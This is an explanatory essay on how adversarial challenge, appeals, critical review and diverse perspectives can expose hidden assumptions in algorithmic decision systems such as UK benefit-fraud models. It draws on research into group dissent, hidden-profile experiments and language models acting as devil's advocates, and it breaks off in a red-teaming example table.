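# Adversarial challenge and diverse perspectives in the oversight of algorithmic systems

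## What does challenging an automated decision system involve?

An automated decision system is software that makes, or strongly shapes, a decision about a person. It may apply fixed rules or use a model trained on past cases. Benefit agencies use such systems to flag suspicious claims, lenders use them to price loans, and hospitals use them to spot patients who are getting worse. More than 60% of Americans live in places where courts use a risk score to help decide whether to hold a defendant before trial (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*).

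A challenge is any organised attempt to show that an automated decision system, or one of its decisions, is wrong. Hired testers may try to make the software fail, a person who has lost a benefit may appeal, and critics may sit on the body that decides whether the agency should use the system. All of these can reveal mistakes, but it is much less clear that they expose the assumptions behind those mistakes. An agency that corrects individual cases without changing those assumptions will keep making more mistakes.

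### An invented benefits office

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a year, of which 300 contain serious errors. It cannot investigate them all, so it uses a model that scores every claim and flags the 1,000 with the highest scores. Investigators find a serious error in 150 of those. The office has therefore investigated 850 people needlessly and missed the other 150 errors.

This model looks good or bad depending on which figure one quotes. It finds five times as many errors as picking 1,000 claims at random, which would find about 30. It classifies 9,000 of the 10,000 claims correctly, or 90%, but a model that flagged nobody would get 97% right. Of every 100 people investigated, 85 had done nothing wrong.

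The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a real system that resembles this one. It scores requests for an advance, which is money that a new claimant of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for before the first regular payment. High-scoring requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them. According to the department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the model is about three times better than random selection at identifying fraud risk. Ministers distinguish this sort of check from an accusation. In an October 2026 answer, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department said it uses no AI or machine learning model to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. A month later, the department was testing a model to choose which Universal Credit claims staff should review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP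 Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

### Five hidden assumptions

The invented office's figures depend on hidden assumptions, even though they look like plain facts about claims. Hidden assumptions are premises that a system depends on but that its builders did not state or test.

A challenge can target the label, which is the answer the model learned to predict. The office wants to find claims with serious errors, but its records show only which claims a past investigator judged to have one. If investigators used to misread the rules on irregular earnings, the model learns the misreading, and tests against the same records count it as correct. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) gives a parallel from criminal justice, where developers want to predict crime but train on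 arrests. For a welfare model in *Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models* (2020), people counted as unlawful recipients if they had received a claim to repay. Everyone else counted as lawful, though their true status was unknown. Payments also stop after a finding of unlawful receipt, so the person's recorded income drops, and a carelessly built model could learn to recognise the consequences of a finding instead of its grounds.

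Investigators' findings also cover only the claims they investigated. If staff used to concentrate on the self-employed, the records contain a lot about the self-employed and little about anyone else. Lenders have the same problem, since they see defaults only among applicants they approved. Coston and colleagues cite evidence that differences between groups in a credit model's performance looked notably smaller among approved borrowers than they were among all applicants. The example assumes 150 missed errors, but a real office could only estimate that number by investigating a random sample of claims that the model had passed. DWP sends its staff a control group alongside the high-risk referrals, which partly remedies the problem.

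Somebody also decided to flag 1,000 claims rather than 500 or 2,000. A lower cut-off catches more errors but leads to more needless investigations, so where to set it depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a claim contains an error, *V* the harm of missing an error and *C* the harm of a needless investigation. Investigating makes sense when *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *V*). So if one in 20 of the claims right at the cut-off contains an error, the office is behaving as though a missed error were 19 times as bad as a needless investigation. The office may believe that, but the ratio may equally be a result of how many investigators it employs. And if *C* includes staff time but leaves out what the claimant goes through, *C* will be too low.

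Another assumption to challenge is that next year will resemble last year. When DWP began profiling everyone on Housing Benefit, which helps with rent, it justified the step with a pilot in which two out of three "high risk" cases were receiving the wrong amount, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). Big Brother Watch is a campaign group, but official figures released under freedom of information law later showed that two-thirds of the claims flagged over three years were legitimate, as reported in The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). The hit rate had roughly halved. The pilot was a poor guide to what followed, perhaps because the caseload changed or because the pilot was never typical. Using a tool in a new place can cause the same problem. *Against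 Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a US pretrial risk tool whose training data had a rate of violent reoffending more than ten times that of some jurisdictions that used it, so those places detained too many people.

The last assumption is that investigation is the right response. Suppose most of the 300 errors come from one badly worded question about rent. Rewriting the question might prevent more errors than the model would ever catch, without investigating anyone. Liu and colleagues argue for treating a predictive system as one option among several and judging it by what happens to people once it is running. The evidence they review is mixed. A six-year randomised trial of data-driven advising at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, while an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts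 suggested weak effects or none. DWP's fairness assessment discusses only two alternatives to its advances model, doing nothing and demanding full evidence from every claimant before any payment, although there are many options between them.

### Three forms of challenge

Red teaming means having people or programs try to make a system fail, or challenge the plan behind it. At the benefits office, testers might submit invented claims that differ in one detail and see which ones the model flags. Before anyone builds the model, they might also ask why the office wants it. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, regard this early questioning as the original purpose of red teaming, and complain that AI developers mostly just attack finished models.

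Contestation is a challenge to a decision by the person affected, or by someone acting for them, through complaint, appeal or court. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) reports a model in which the person learns of the decision, learns that it can be challenged, gets an explanation, and has some way to trigger a review. Someone must also decide beforehand what people can contest. This matters in the invented example because the office eventually clears the 850, so they have no adverse ruling to appeal. They object to having been picked out, which an ordinary appeal does not cover. According to DWP's published record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, claimants can appeal payment decisions as usual, but there is no separate process for the model.

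Some writers stretch contestation to cover objections to a system's design before anyone uses it. Such objections fit better under critical review, which means including people likely to object, such as affected groups or outside experts, in the process that approves or monitors a system. In Amsterdam, for instance, a council that included benefit recipients objected to the city's planned welfare model. Reviewers need more than a checklist because, as Coston and colleagues point out, a list of steps to complete before launch presumes there will be a launch. They propose starting with what the agency would ask if it could know the future, which in child protection might be whether a child will come to harm in the next year. The reviewers then compare this with what the data record, such as a second call to a hotline, and ask for which families the two are likely to differ.

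In principle, each form of challenge can reach the following:

| Hidden assumption | Red teaming | Contestation | Critical review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the label records | If testers can check labels against case files | If appeals keep overturning the same kind of finding | Yes, by asking what the label ought to record |
| Whom the data cover | By trying out kinds of claimant who are rare in the data | Poorly; people missing from the data may have no decision to contest | If reviewers know the missing groups |
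| How the two errors are traded off | Can count both errors, cannot say which is worse | Can show what an investigation does to a person | Yes; it is a question of values |
| Whether next year resembles last year | By simulating changed conditions | Only after decisions have gone wrong | If the review continues after launch |
| Whether investigation is the right response | Only if the brief includes the plan | Rarely; an appeal takes the policy as given | Yes, if reviewers may reject the system |

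A challenge can show that an output is wrong without questioning the premise behind it. A claimant can prove an output wrong with evidence from a single case, such as payslips showing that the claim was in order. A faulty premise is harder to detect, because the system may pass every test based on the same premise. For example, DWP counts a model's referral as correct if an employee then refuses payment. The employee sees no risk score and does not know that a model referred the case, so they cannot simply be deferring to it. But the model learned from the outcomes of past requests. If staff have long shared a mistaken idea of what fraud looks like, the model's referrals will match their decisions and its performance figures will look fine.

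Many errors in the same direction can still suggest a problem with a system's premises. DWP found that its model was more likely to refer people in some age groups than those aged 35 to 44, although those referrals were less likely to be correct. The model also referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, and staff then turned down the two groups at equivalent rates. The department's response is to retrain the model, which may well narrow the gaps but does not reopen the question of what should count as a correct referral, or whether a risk model is the right tool.

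### Where these practices come from

The best-known official challenger is the Catholic Church's Promoter of the Faith, popularly called the devil's advocate. The Church established the office in 1587, and its holder, a canon lawyer, argued against each candidate for sainthood by disputing the evidence and the miracles. John Paul II reduced the role in 1983. The phrase "devil's advocate" now covers anyone assigned to argue against a proposal, whatever they believe. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth concludes from experiments that authentic dissent, from someone who holds the opposing view, improves a group's decisions more than assigned dissent does.

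In 1969 the management researcher Richard Mason proposed a method, later known as dialectical inquiry, for bringing the assumptions behind plans into the open. One side presents a plan, and another goes beyond criticizing it by presenting a counterplan built on opposite assumptions. Both sides must argue from the same data in front of the managers who will decide.

Majumdar and colleagues trace red teams to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, ran simulations in which red stood for the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red team units, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to question the assumptions in their own side's plans. Computer security already had a narrower version. From the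 1980s, the US National Security Agency used independent teams to imitate attackers and look for weaknesses in classified systems. Few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise up to that point.

Contestation grew out of law, and its aim is justice for the person affected by a decision. Courts and administrators have long worked under the principle that an authority should hear people before deciding against them, and appeals and complaints extend that protection to decisions already made. Any improvement to the process that produced the decision is a by-product, which may help explain why an appeal can succeed without changing that process.

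### The case for challenge and the case against

Supporters of challenge point out that builders cannot test an assumption they have not noticed. Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan, in *Shaping Our Tools*, add that machine learning makes such assumptions harder to notice. Engineers wrote the rules of older expert systems, and professionals could read them, whereas a trained model derives its rules from data, sometimes in a form that nobody can inspect. They consider it insufficient to publish information about the system or attach explanations to its outputs, because people can receive both passively. Being able to dispute a prediction gets people to engage with its reasoning and lets them contribute knowledge that the data lack, such as why a claimant's income jumped in March. If this is right, challenge should uncover problems that an organisation's ordinary testing missed, including some in the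 system's design as well as in single cases.

One objection to letting people challenge automated decisions, raised by Wang and colleagues, is that adequate means of doing so use up the efficiency that justified automation. They do not conclude that agencies should do without challenge, and they cite the Dutch welfare-fraud algorithm that wrongly accused 30,000 parents as an example of what happens without it. They conclude instead that such systems are illegitimate until the developer shows otherwise, which suggests that not building a system is better than building one and letting people challenge it. Agencies also object that openness helps cheats. DWP withholds its model's architecture and training data under the law-enforcement exemption to freedom of information, so challengers can argue only about outputs. A third worry, which Majumdar and colleagues report about AI red teaming, is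 that the exercise is merely performative without a process for turning findings into changes. On this view, the benefits office could hire testers, hear every appeal and correct each error brought to it, and still investigate some 850 people next year whose claims were in order.

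## Why might disagreement reveal what a review team misses?

A review team can correct only what somebody on it notices. If everyone who reviews the benefits office's model trusts past investigators' findings, nobody will think to check them. Someone who disagrees might help because they do not share that trust. Even a dissenter who is wrong might help, if the argument prompts colleagues to recheck the evidence. Philosophers and modellers have tried to work out when disagreement should help, and psychologists have tested the idea on groups of people.

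### Longino's four conditions

The philosopher of science Helen Longino points out that evidence needs interpreting. A repaid benefit claim counts as evidence of fraud only if one assumes that honest people seldom have to repay. Longino calls such premises background assumptions, and people who share one tend not to recognize it as an assumption. She therefore argues that individual care cannot guarantee objectivity, and that a community achieves it through criticism. In her account, criticism can correct shared assumptions if the community meets four conditions.

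| Condition | What Longino requires | What it might mean at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Venues | Publicly recognised places for criticising evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning | A panel that may question the label and the plan as well as the accuracy figures |
| Uptake | Beliefs change over time in response to criticism; tolerating it is not enough | The office changes or drops the model when an objection holds up |
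| Public standards | Known criteria that both sides can appeal to when they judge a claim | Published tests that critics can apply too |
| Tempered equality of authority | Arguments count on their merits, whatever the speaker's rank, though expertise may still carry weight | A claimant's adviser gets an answer on the same terms as the head of fraud |

Uptake is probably the easiest condition to fake. An agency can hold a consultation and then launch the same model, which satisfies the first condition, a venue for criticism, but not the second, uptake. Longino also thinks a community needs diverse perspectives, since a good venue is of little use if nobody in it sees anything to criticise.

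A common objection is that these conditions admit too many dissenting views. Levisohn (2001), in *Inclusion and Objectivity*, raises the case of Thabo Mbeki, the South African president whose public doubts about the cause of AIDS drew attention to a few researchers who denied the role of HIV. If a community must hear every critic as an equal, doctors might spend years answering people who are wrong while patients go untreated.

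One reply is that the conditions bind critics as well. Dissenters who repeat a claim without addressing the answers to it fail at uptake themselves, and if they accept no common standard of evidence, nobody can judge whether they are right. A community can then stop answering an objection that it has already met on the merits. This seems right, but somebody still has to decide whether an objection has been met, and in a benefits agency that will usually be the agency itself. Wray (1999), in *A Defense of Longino's Social Epistemology*, defends Longino against another complaint, that social influences of any kind only distort inquiry, by arguing that social factors do not all affect inquiry in the same way.

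### When mistakes cancel out

Longino's conditions concern how people criticise one another, and they put no figure on what a difference of view is worth. For numerical estimates there is an exact answer, which Scott Page, in *Making the Difference* (2007), calls the Diversity Prediction Theorem. If several people guess a number and the group adopts the average of their guesses, then:

squared error of the group = average squared error of its members − variance of their guesses

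The variance is the average squared difference between the guesses and their mean. The identity follows from splitting each person's error into two parts, the difference between their guess and the group's mean and the difference between that mean and the truth. Squaring the sum of the two parts gives both squares plus a cross term. Differences from a mean add up to zero, so the cross terms vanish when averaged over the group. Rearranging what remains gives the identity.

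Suppose three reviewers estimate how many claims in a batch of 100 contain a serious error, and the true number is 10.

| Guesses | Group's average | Squared error of the group | Average squared error of members | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 12, 15 | 11 | 1 | 15 | 14 |
| 14, 15, 16 | 15 | 25 | 25.67 | 0.67 |
| 10, 15, 20 | 15 | 25 | 41.67 | 16.67 |
| 7, 14, 15 | 12 | 4 | 16.67 | 12.67 |
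| 14, 15, 20 | 16.33 | 40.11 | 47 | 6.89 |

The first group's average is very accurate, although none of its members' guesses are. One guesses too low and two guess too high, so their mistakes mostly cancel. The second group looks better to its own members because they nearly agree, but all three may rely on old case files in which investigators misread the rules on irregular earnings and so recorded too many errors. Averaging cannot remove a mistake that everyone makes in the same direction, so the group's average is about as wrong as its typical member.

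Page illustrates the identity with seven analysts who predicted the order of the first dozen picks in the 2005 American football draft. Their average squared error was 137.3 and the variance of their predictions was 102.9, so the group's squared error was 34.4. The best single analyst's squared error was 75. Page concludes that diversity matters as much as individual accuracy.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) argues that this conclusion is too strong. Both terms on the right-hand side depend on the same guesses, so raising the variance can also change the other term. In the table, the guesses in the third row have 25 times the variance of those in the second, but the group's error is the same.

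The last two rows replace the reviewer who guessed 16. A newcomer who guesses 7 is also wrong, but the group's squared error falls from 25 to 4 because the new guess errs in the opposite direction. A newcomer who guesses 20 also dissents but increases the group's error. A team that shares a premise therefore needs someone whose errors have a different source, but it cannot use the identity to predict who that will be.

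### The dispute over diversity and ability

Reviewers also search for improvements. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Page reported that teams picked at random searched more successfully than teams made up of the best individuals.

In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) reran the simulation behind this claim. The problem is a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height between 1 and 100, where a higher point is a better answer. A problem solver is a list of three numbers, such as 12, 4 and 5, that set how many steps ahead it checks. It moves whenever the point it checks is higher than its current one, and it repeats its list until none of its numbers leads to a higher point. In a team, each solver starts where the previous one stopped.

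Grim and colleagues found that a team of the nine best solvers reached an average height of 92.53, while a team of nine randomly chosen solvers reached 94.82. The random team did better in 97.6% of 1,000 runs, though by only about 2%. The best solvers did worse as a team because they resembled one another. On one ring, all nine of their lists contained both 4 and 12, so they were likely to get stuck in the same places.

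Hong and Page also proved a theorem, for which Page gives four conditions:

- The problem is hard enough that no individual always finds the best answer.
- Everyone has some relevant skill, so that each solver gets stuck in only a limited number of places.
- For any answer short of the best, somebody can find an improvement.
- The teams are reasonably large and come from a large pool.

Given these, a randomly chosen team almost always outperforms a team of the best individuals.

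In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it. It also needs every possible answer to have a different value, since otherwise a solver could move between equally good answers without improving anything. She argues that even with this condition added, the theorem establishes very little. If fifty solvers are drawn at random from a set of six, with repeats allowed, they will almost certainly include all six, and the assumptions guarantee that all six together find the best answer. If 10,000 are drawn and the best fifty kept, those will almost certainly be fifty copies of the single best solver, and the assumptions guarantee that fifty copies do no better than one. The first group does better because the second contains only copies of one solver, but an employer choosing among job applicants cannot hire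 copies of the same person.

Thompson also reran the simulation, using teams whose lists differed as much as possible. These teams did worse than the typical random team, so she attributes the result to randomness, not diversity. Grim and colleagues disagree with that explanation. They say the missing condition is easy to add and that some diverse teams do regularly beat random ones.

They also think many people have read far too much into the result. On a random ring, success on one problem doesn't predict success on the next, so the "best" solvers were the luckiest. When Grim and colleagues made neighbouring points similar in height, some solvers did well on one ring after another, as an expert would, and teams of these experts typically beat the more diverse teams. Another replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat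 ability but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. The evidence from people is thin and mixed. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, one team of researchers confirmed the prediction when participants guessed the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same participants worked on an abstract statistical problem.

A bigger difficulty with applying the theorem to hidden assumptions is that it leaves out disagreement. Romaniega points out that, under its premises, every solver ranks the possible answers the same way and every team ends up unanimous. Reviewers at the benefits office may differ over how bad a needless investigation is, so a change that one considers an improvement may look worse to another. Page's more modest advice is easier to defend. He argues that if everyone in an organisation sees a problem the same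 way, they all get stuck together, so the organisation should sometimes bring in outsiders, who need only be fairly capable and different. He means different in how they picture and tackle a problem. He distinguishes this from differences in race, gender and age, though he expects the two kinds often to go together.

### Hidden profile experiments

In the simulation, each solver picks up exactly where the last one stopped, but people in a meeting have to tell each other what they know, and they often fail to. Psychologists study this with the hidden profile task, in which each member of a group receives some facts that everybody has and some that nobody else has. The facts any one member has favour a wrong option, and the right one becomes clear only when members combine their private facts. The same problem can easily arise in a review. A data scientist may know that the model's labels came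 from old investigations, and a caseworker may know that investigators used to misread the rules on irregular earnings. Neither fact is alarming alone, but together they suggest that some of the labels may be wrong.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked 135 three-person groups of students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. Each participant saw only six of each candidate's ten points, chosen so that C looked evenly balanced and every rival seemed to have four good points and two bad ones. In pretests, 87% of people with the full information chose C, compared with 11% of people with only one member's share of it.

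Participants studied their sheets, handed them back and privately named a favourite. The researchers then formed most of the groups based on those favourites. In a control condition, every member received all the information.

| Group before discussion | Chose the right candidate |
|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, but nobody favoured the right one | 12 of 46 (26%) |
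| Disagreed, and one member favoured the right one | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

The second row is the most interesting for a review team because every member of those groups started out wrong, yet the groups still did better than those whose members were all wrong in the same way. Videotapes of the discussions suggest why. Groups with some disagreement talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups in agreement, and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 54%. They also said more about Candidate C, which statistically accounted for their better choices. Members of one group in agreement only named the candidate they all preferred and exchanged no other information.

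The degree of disagreement within a group hardly mattered. Groups split two against one chose correctly 44% of the time, and groups with three different favourites did so 43% of the time. A single dissenter was enough to get most of the benefit, which is encouraging for organisations that cannot recruit many critics. However, 38% of the groups in which someone backed C, the right choice, still chose somebody else.

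The comparison between the first two rows is fairly weak. It rests on 14 correct groups, and the difference only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.044). The researchers also did not assign people's favourites, so participants who picked C from misleading information may have been unusual in other ways. Groups in the last row did far better than all the others. Where an agency can give every reviewer the full file, it should probably do that before considering how to combine reviewers who disagree.

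An earlier experiment found no benefit from conflict. Garold Stasser and William Titus, who introduced the task in 1985, found that 83% of groups chose the best option when everyone had all the facts, but only 18% did when the facts were divided among the members. They expected conflict to help, so in some groups they gave two members information that favoured one wrong option and the other two information that favoured another. These groups chose correctly 12% of the time, against 24% for groups whose members all had information favouring the same option. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think this way of creating conflict did not work well because people's preferences only loosely follow the facts they receive, so they sorted participants by stated preference instead. Their explanation is reasonable, but they offered it after the fact, and the two experiments also differ in other ways, including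 group size.

### Assigned and authentic dissent

An agency can appoint a devil's advocate even when nobody sincerely objects to its plan, or nobody will admit to objecting. Much of the research on this practice is favourable. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis as evidence that formal techniques for creating dissent improve group decisions. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) reports a later experiment comparing groups that used a devil's advocate, dialectical inquiry (which sets a plan against a counterplan), or an expert-based approach. The devil's advocate groups considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than either of the others.

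*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, 1994) reports an experiment in which 25 groups worked on a loosely defined planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, though they took longer to produce a plan. This is a little surprising, since Richard Mason designed dialectical inquiry to bring out assumptions. Every group used one of the two techniques, so the experiment did not compare either with ordinary discussion. Groups whose members scored low on cognitive complexity, roughly the ability to see a problem from several sides, made worse recommendations with a devil's advocate than the other groups did.

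*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere minority with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion matched the assigned role, one whose real opinion contradicted it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. People came up with more and better solutions when they faced the sincere minority than when they faced any of the advocates. Assigning the role seems to have made dissent less useful even when the advocate believed the argument and the others knew it.

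*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) compared real disagreement with the use of a devil's advocate among 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations, rather than students. Some three-person groups agreed at the start and others did not, and some of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how far each group looked for information that supported the option it already preferred. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did, partly because it made groups less confident.

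A devil's advocate can strengthen the view they are meant to test. Nemeth and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the technique mostly led people to think up support for what they already believed. Because members know that the objections are part of an exercise, they may treat each one as something to rebut, and so rehearse the case for their own side. The objections may also be weak. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people assigned to the role struggled to argue for points they did not believe. And when the advocate concedes as planned, the group may feel that its plan has survived a serious attack. A sincere dissenter is harder to dismiss, because colleagues have to ask why someone who has seen the same evidence still disagrees.

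The studies conflict less than they seem to. Most of the favourable ones compare a devil's advocate with no organised dissent, while the unfavourable ones compare it with real dissent, and an assigned critic can be better than none but worse than a sincere one. The researchers also measured different things, including the quality of a final recommendation, the thoughts people listed and the articles they asked to read. A group might choose a better plan after a prepared critique without becoming more open-minded. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues add that a formal technique gives the discussion a structure, and that this structure alone could improve decisions.

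Real disagreement and an assigned devil's advocate can also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied whether groups that repeatedly divided money between two alternatives would persist with a losing course of action or put even more into it, which is called escalation of commitment. Escalation fell in groups whose members really disagreed and which also used a devil's advocate. Perhaps the formal role made people who already had doubts feel free to voice them. This may be the most relevant of these results for an agency that has spent years and a good deal of money on a model, since a review should be able to recommend abandoning the project.

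### Language models as devil's advocates

Having a language model challenge the group spares a colleague from raising awkward objections at every meeting. In 2024 Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues tried this with groups that were making risk predictions. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* summarises the results as showing that the model's challenges led groups to examine the information more carefully and could improve decisions under the right conditions.

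*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with a hidden profile. In it, 138 three-person groups used text chat to choose among three candidates for a university post. In two-thirds of the groups, a language model followed the conversation and could summarise it, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. The model was not told which candidate was best. Without it, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) agreed on the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) when it wrote to members privately and the same number when it wrote to the whole group.

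This is a big improvement, but the experiment cannot show how much of it came from the devil's advocate, because every assisted group could receive all three kinds of message. Some of the gain may also have come from helping people to agree, since a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and assisted groups were much more likely to vote unanimously overall. Groups did share more information when the model addressed everyone, mentioning an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without help. When the model wrote to members privately, the average was 1.9, too small a rise to distinguish from chance.

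Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, ran a similar test with 281 groups of five, who had to choose a city for a sporting event. In some groups, a language model encouraged everyone to contribute and tracked pros and cons, but did not argue against the group. These groups shared more information but did not make better choices. Other groups had human facilitators instead, who also made no significant difference to the choice.

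The missing devil's advocate might explain why the two experiments came out differently, but so might the groups' starting points. Alsobay and colleagues arranged the facts so that every member's share favoured the same wrong city, whereas in the hiring task the members' facts pointed to different candidates. The pilot experiment had already shown that the first situation is much harder. This explanation is only a guess, because the two studies also used different models and group sizes. If it is right, a language model helps groups that already disagree and does much less for those that share a false premise. Córdova and colleagues suggest giving all members the same initial bias as a harder test.

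Differences in rank add another difficulty. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and gave the junior reasons to prefer a different option. Juniors were more satisfied with the discussion and its outcome when a language model posted its own counterarguments. In another condition, juniors could also write to the model privately, and it paraphrased their points and posted them as its own. The researchers expected this to protect juniors, but their average rating of how safe they felt to speak fell to 3.17, from 4.25 with no AI. These juniors had watched the seniors dismiss their arguments, and one senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

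Those objections were authentic, but they lost their force once the seniors took them for machine output. This fits Nemeth and colleagues' finding with human advocates that people respond differently to an argument when they think somebody really holds it. Final decisions followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior also said that an AI devil's advocate made them feel less alone, but another doubted that it was worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same. An agency could easily mistake this comfort for influence over the decision.

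### From the laboratory to a real review

Participants in the pilot experiment knew that one candidate was clearly the best and that each of them held facts the others lacked, so they had a reason to keep searching. Reviewers at a benefits office do not know whether the model has a serious flaw, and they can always conclude that they have searched hard enough. They have no answer sheet to check afterwards, so somebody would have to estimate what they missed.

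Pooling what reviewers know would settle the matter if the flaw were factual, as with the misread rules on irregular earnings. But reviewers could share every fact they have and still disagree about how many needless investigations to accept to avoid missing one error, and an experiment that scores groups against a correct answer can't evaluate that discussion. Córdova and colleagues say it remains an open question whether their method helps when there is no decisive fact to bring out or no correct answer to reach.

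In a hidden profile experiment, the researchers make sure that the group members hold all the necessary information between them. A real review may need a fact that only claimants know, such as how they understood a badly worded question about rent. Three officials with different opinions could argue for hours without discovering it. Disagreement helps a team use the information it already has, but only changing who is invited or what evidence they see can add to that information.

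The participants are another reason for caution. Most were students or online volunteers who met strangers once and had nothing to lose by speaking up. The study of employees and managers is closer to working life, but it measured how people looked for information, not whether they decided better. Real dissenters have bosses and may have something to lose. They also have months or years of experience with the system, which could make them more useful than a participant given six facts per candidate. So the percentages from these experiments do not predict how often a review would succeed.

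People who agree at the start examine less of the evidence. This finding is the most likely to carry over to model review because it does not depend on there being a right answer. As an easy precaution, the office could ask each reviewer, before they discuss a model, to write down privately whether it should go ahead and what its main risk is. Nearly identical answers may mean that the model is sound, or that the reviewers resemble the group that guessed 14, 15 and 16. The office cannot tell which from the answers alone, so this would be a good time to bring in somebody from outside.

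## What does red teaming find, and what does it miss?

An organisation can commission a red team to get an outside view of its system. Outside testers did not design the system and have no reason to defend it, but they work to a brief that usually comes from the organisation. The organisation's assumptions can therefore shape the results before testing begins.

### An exercise step by step

If the benefits office hires a red team, it must first decide whether the team will test only the scoring model or the whole process, including the claim form, the staff who receive the flags and the letters those staff send. If most errors come from the badly worded question about rent, a team that tests only the model will miss the main problem.

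The office must also define failure, which could be a fraudulent claim that the model passes or an honest claim that it flags. Under the first definition, the team will produce a list of ways to cheat, and even skilled testers will not report the 850 needless investigations. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that sponsors write down beforehand which weakness they are looking for, why it takes priority and how much risk they would accept.

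Recruitment also affects what a red team finds. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises on generative AI (models that produce text or images) and found three kinds of team: hand-picked experts, crowds of paid workers or volunteers, and other language models. Crowds spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and tended to return to whatever was easiest to break. Experts had more time and explored risks in more depth, but the choice of experts limits what they find, so an office that recruits only fraud specialists will mostly learn about fraud.

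The sponsor has the least control over the attack itself, because testers decide what to try. But the sponsor still sets their pay, deadline and access, and a bonus for each success gives testers a reason to repeat whatever worked last time.

Someone then has to judge whether each attempt succeeded. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, had two people rate every conversation in a chatbot exercise and explain their ratings. When the two ratings differed widely, a third person read both explanations and gave a separate rating. Agreement among raters was 0.50, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. They disagreed, for instance, over whether a fictional story containing a stereotype broke a rule against stereotypes. At the benefits office, the fraud investigators would be the natural judges, but the model learned what counts as fraud from their decisions.

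Outsiders can learn only what a red team's report discloses. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful output, and only one led to the publication of a full set of attacks (38,961). Developers have some reason for secrecy, since examples can help attackers. Feffer and colleagues propose that reports at least list the important risks the team knowingly left untested.

The next step is to fix the problems, and here the sponsor's interests matter as much as its assumptions. All six exercises found problems, but none led the developer to withhold its model. Feffer and colleagues suspect that internal teams may never recommend withholding a model, while outsiders might recommend it but have no power to require it. The last step is a retest. Repeating the original attacks shows only whether the office has dealt with those examples, so testers also need new attacks of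 the same kind.

### Testing a scoring system

Most published red teaming concerns chatbots, whose failures people can often recognise by reading the output. A scoring model produces a number, which rarely looks wrong on its own, so testers need something to compare it with.

Researchers studying discrimination have long used matched applications that differ in one trait. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that invented CVs got about 50% more replies from employers in Boston and Chicago under white-sounding names than under Black-sounding ones. A red team could do the same with claims. Say it invents 200 claimants and enters each one twice, once as an employee and once as self-employed, with the same income and rent:

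| | Flagged as self-employed | Not flagged as self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as employee | 14 | 4 |
| Not flagged as employee | 32 | 150 |

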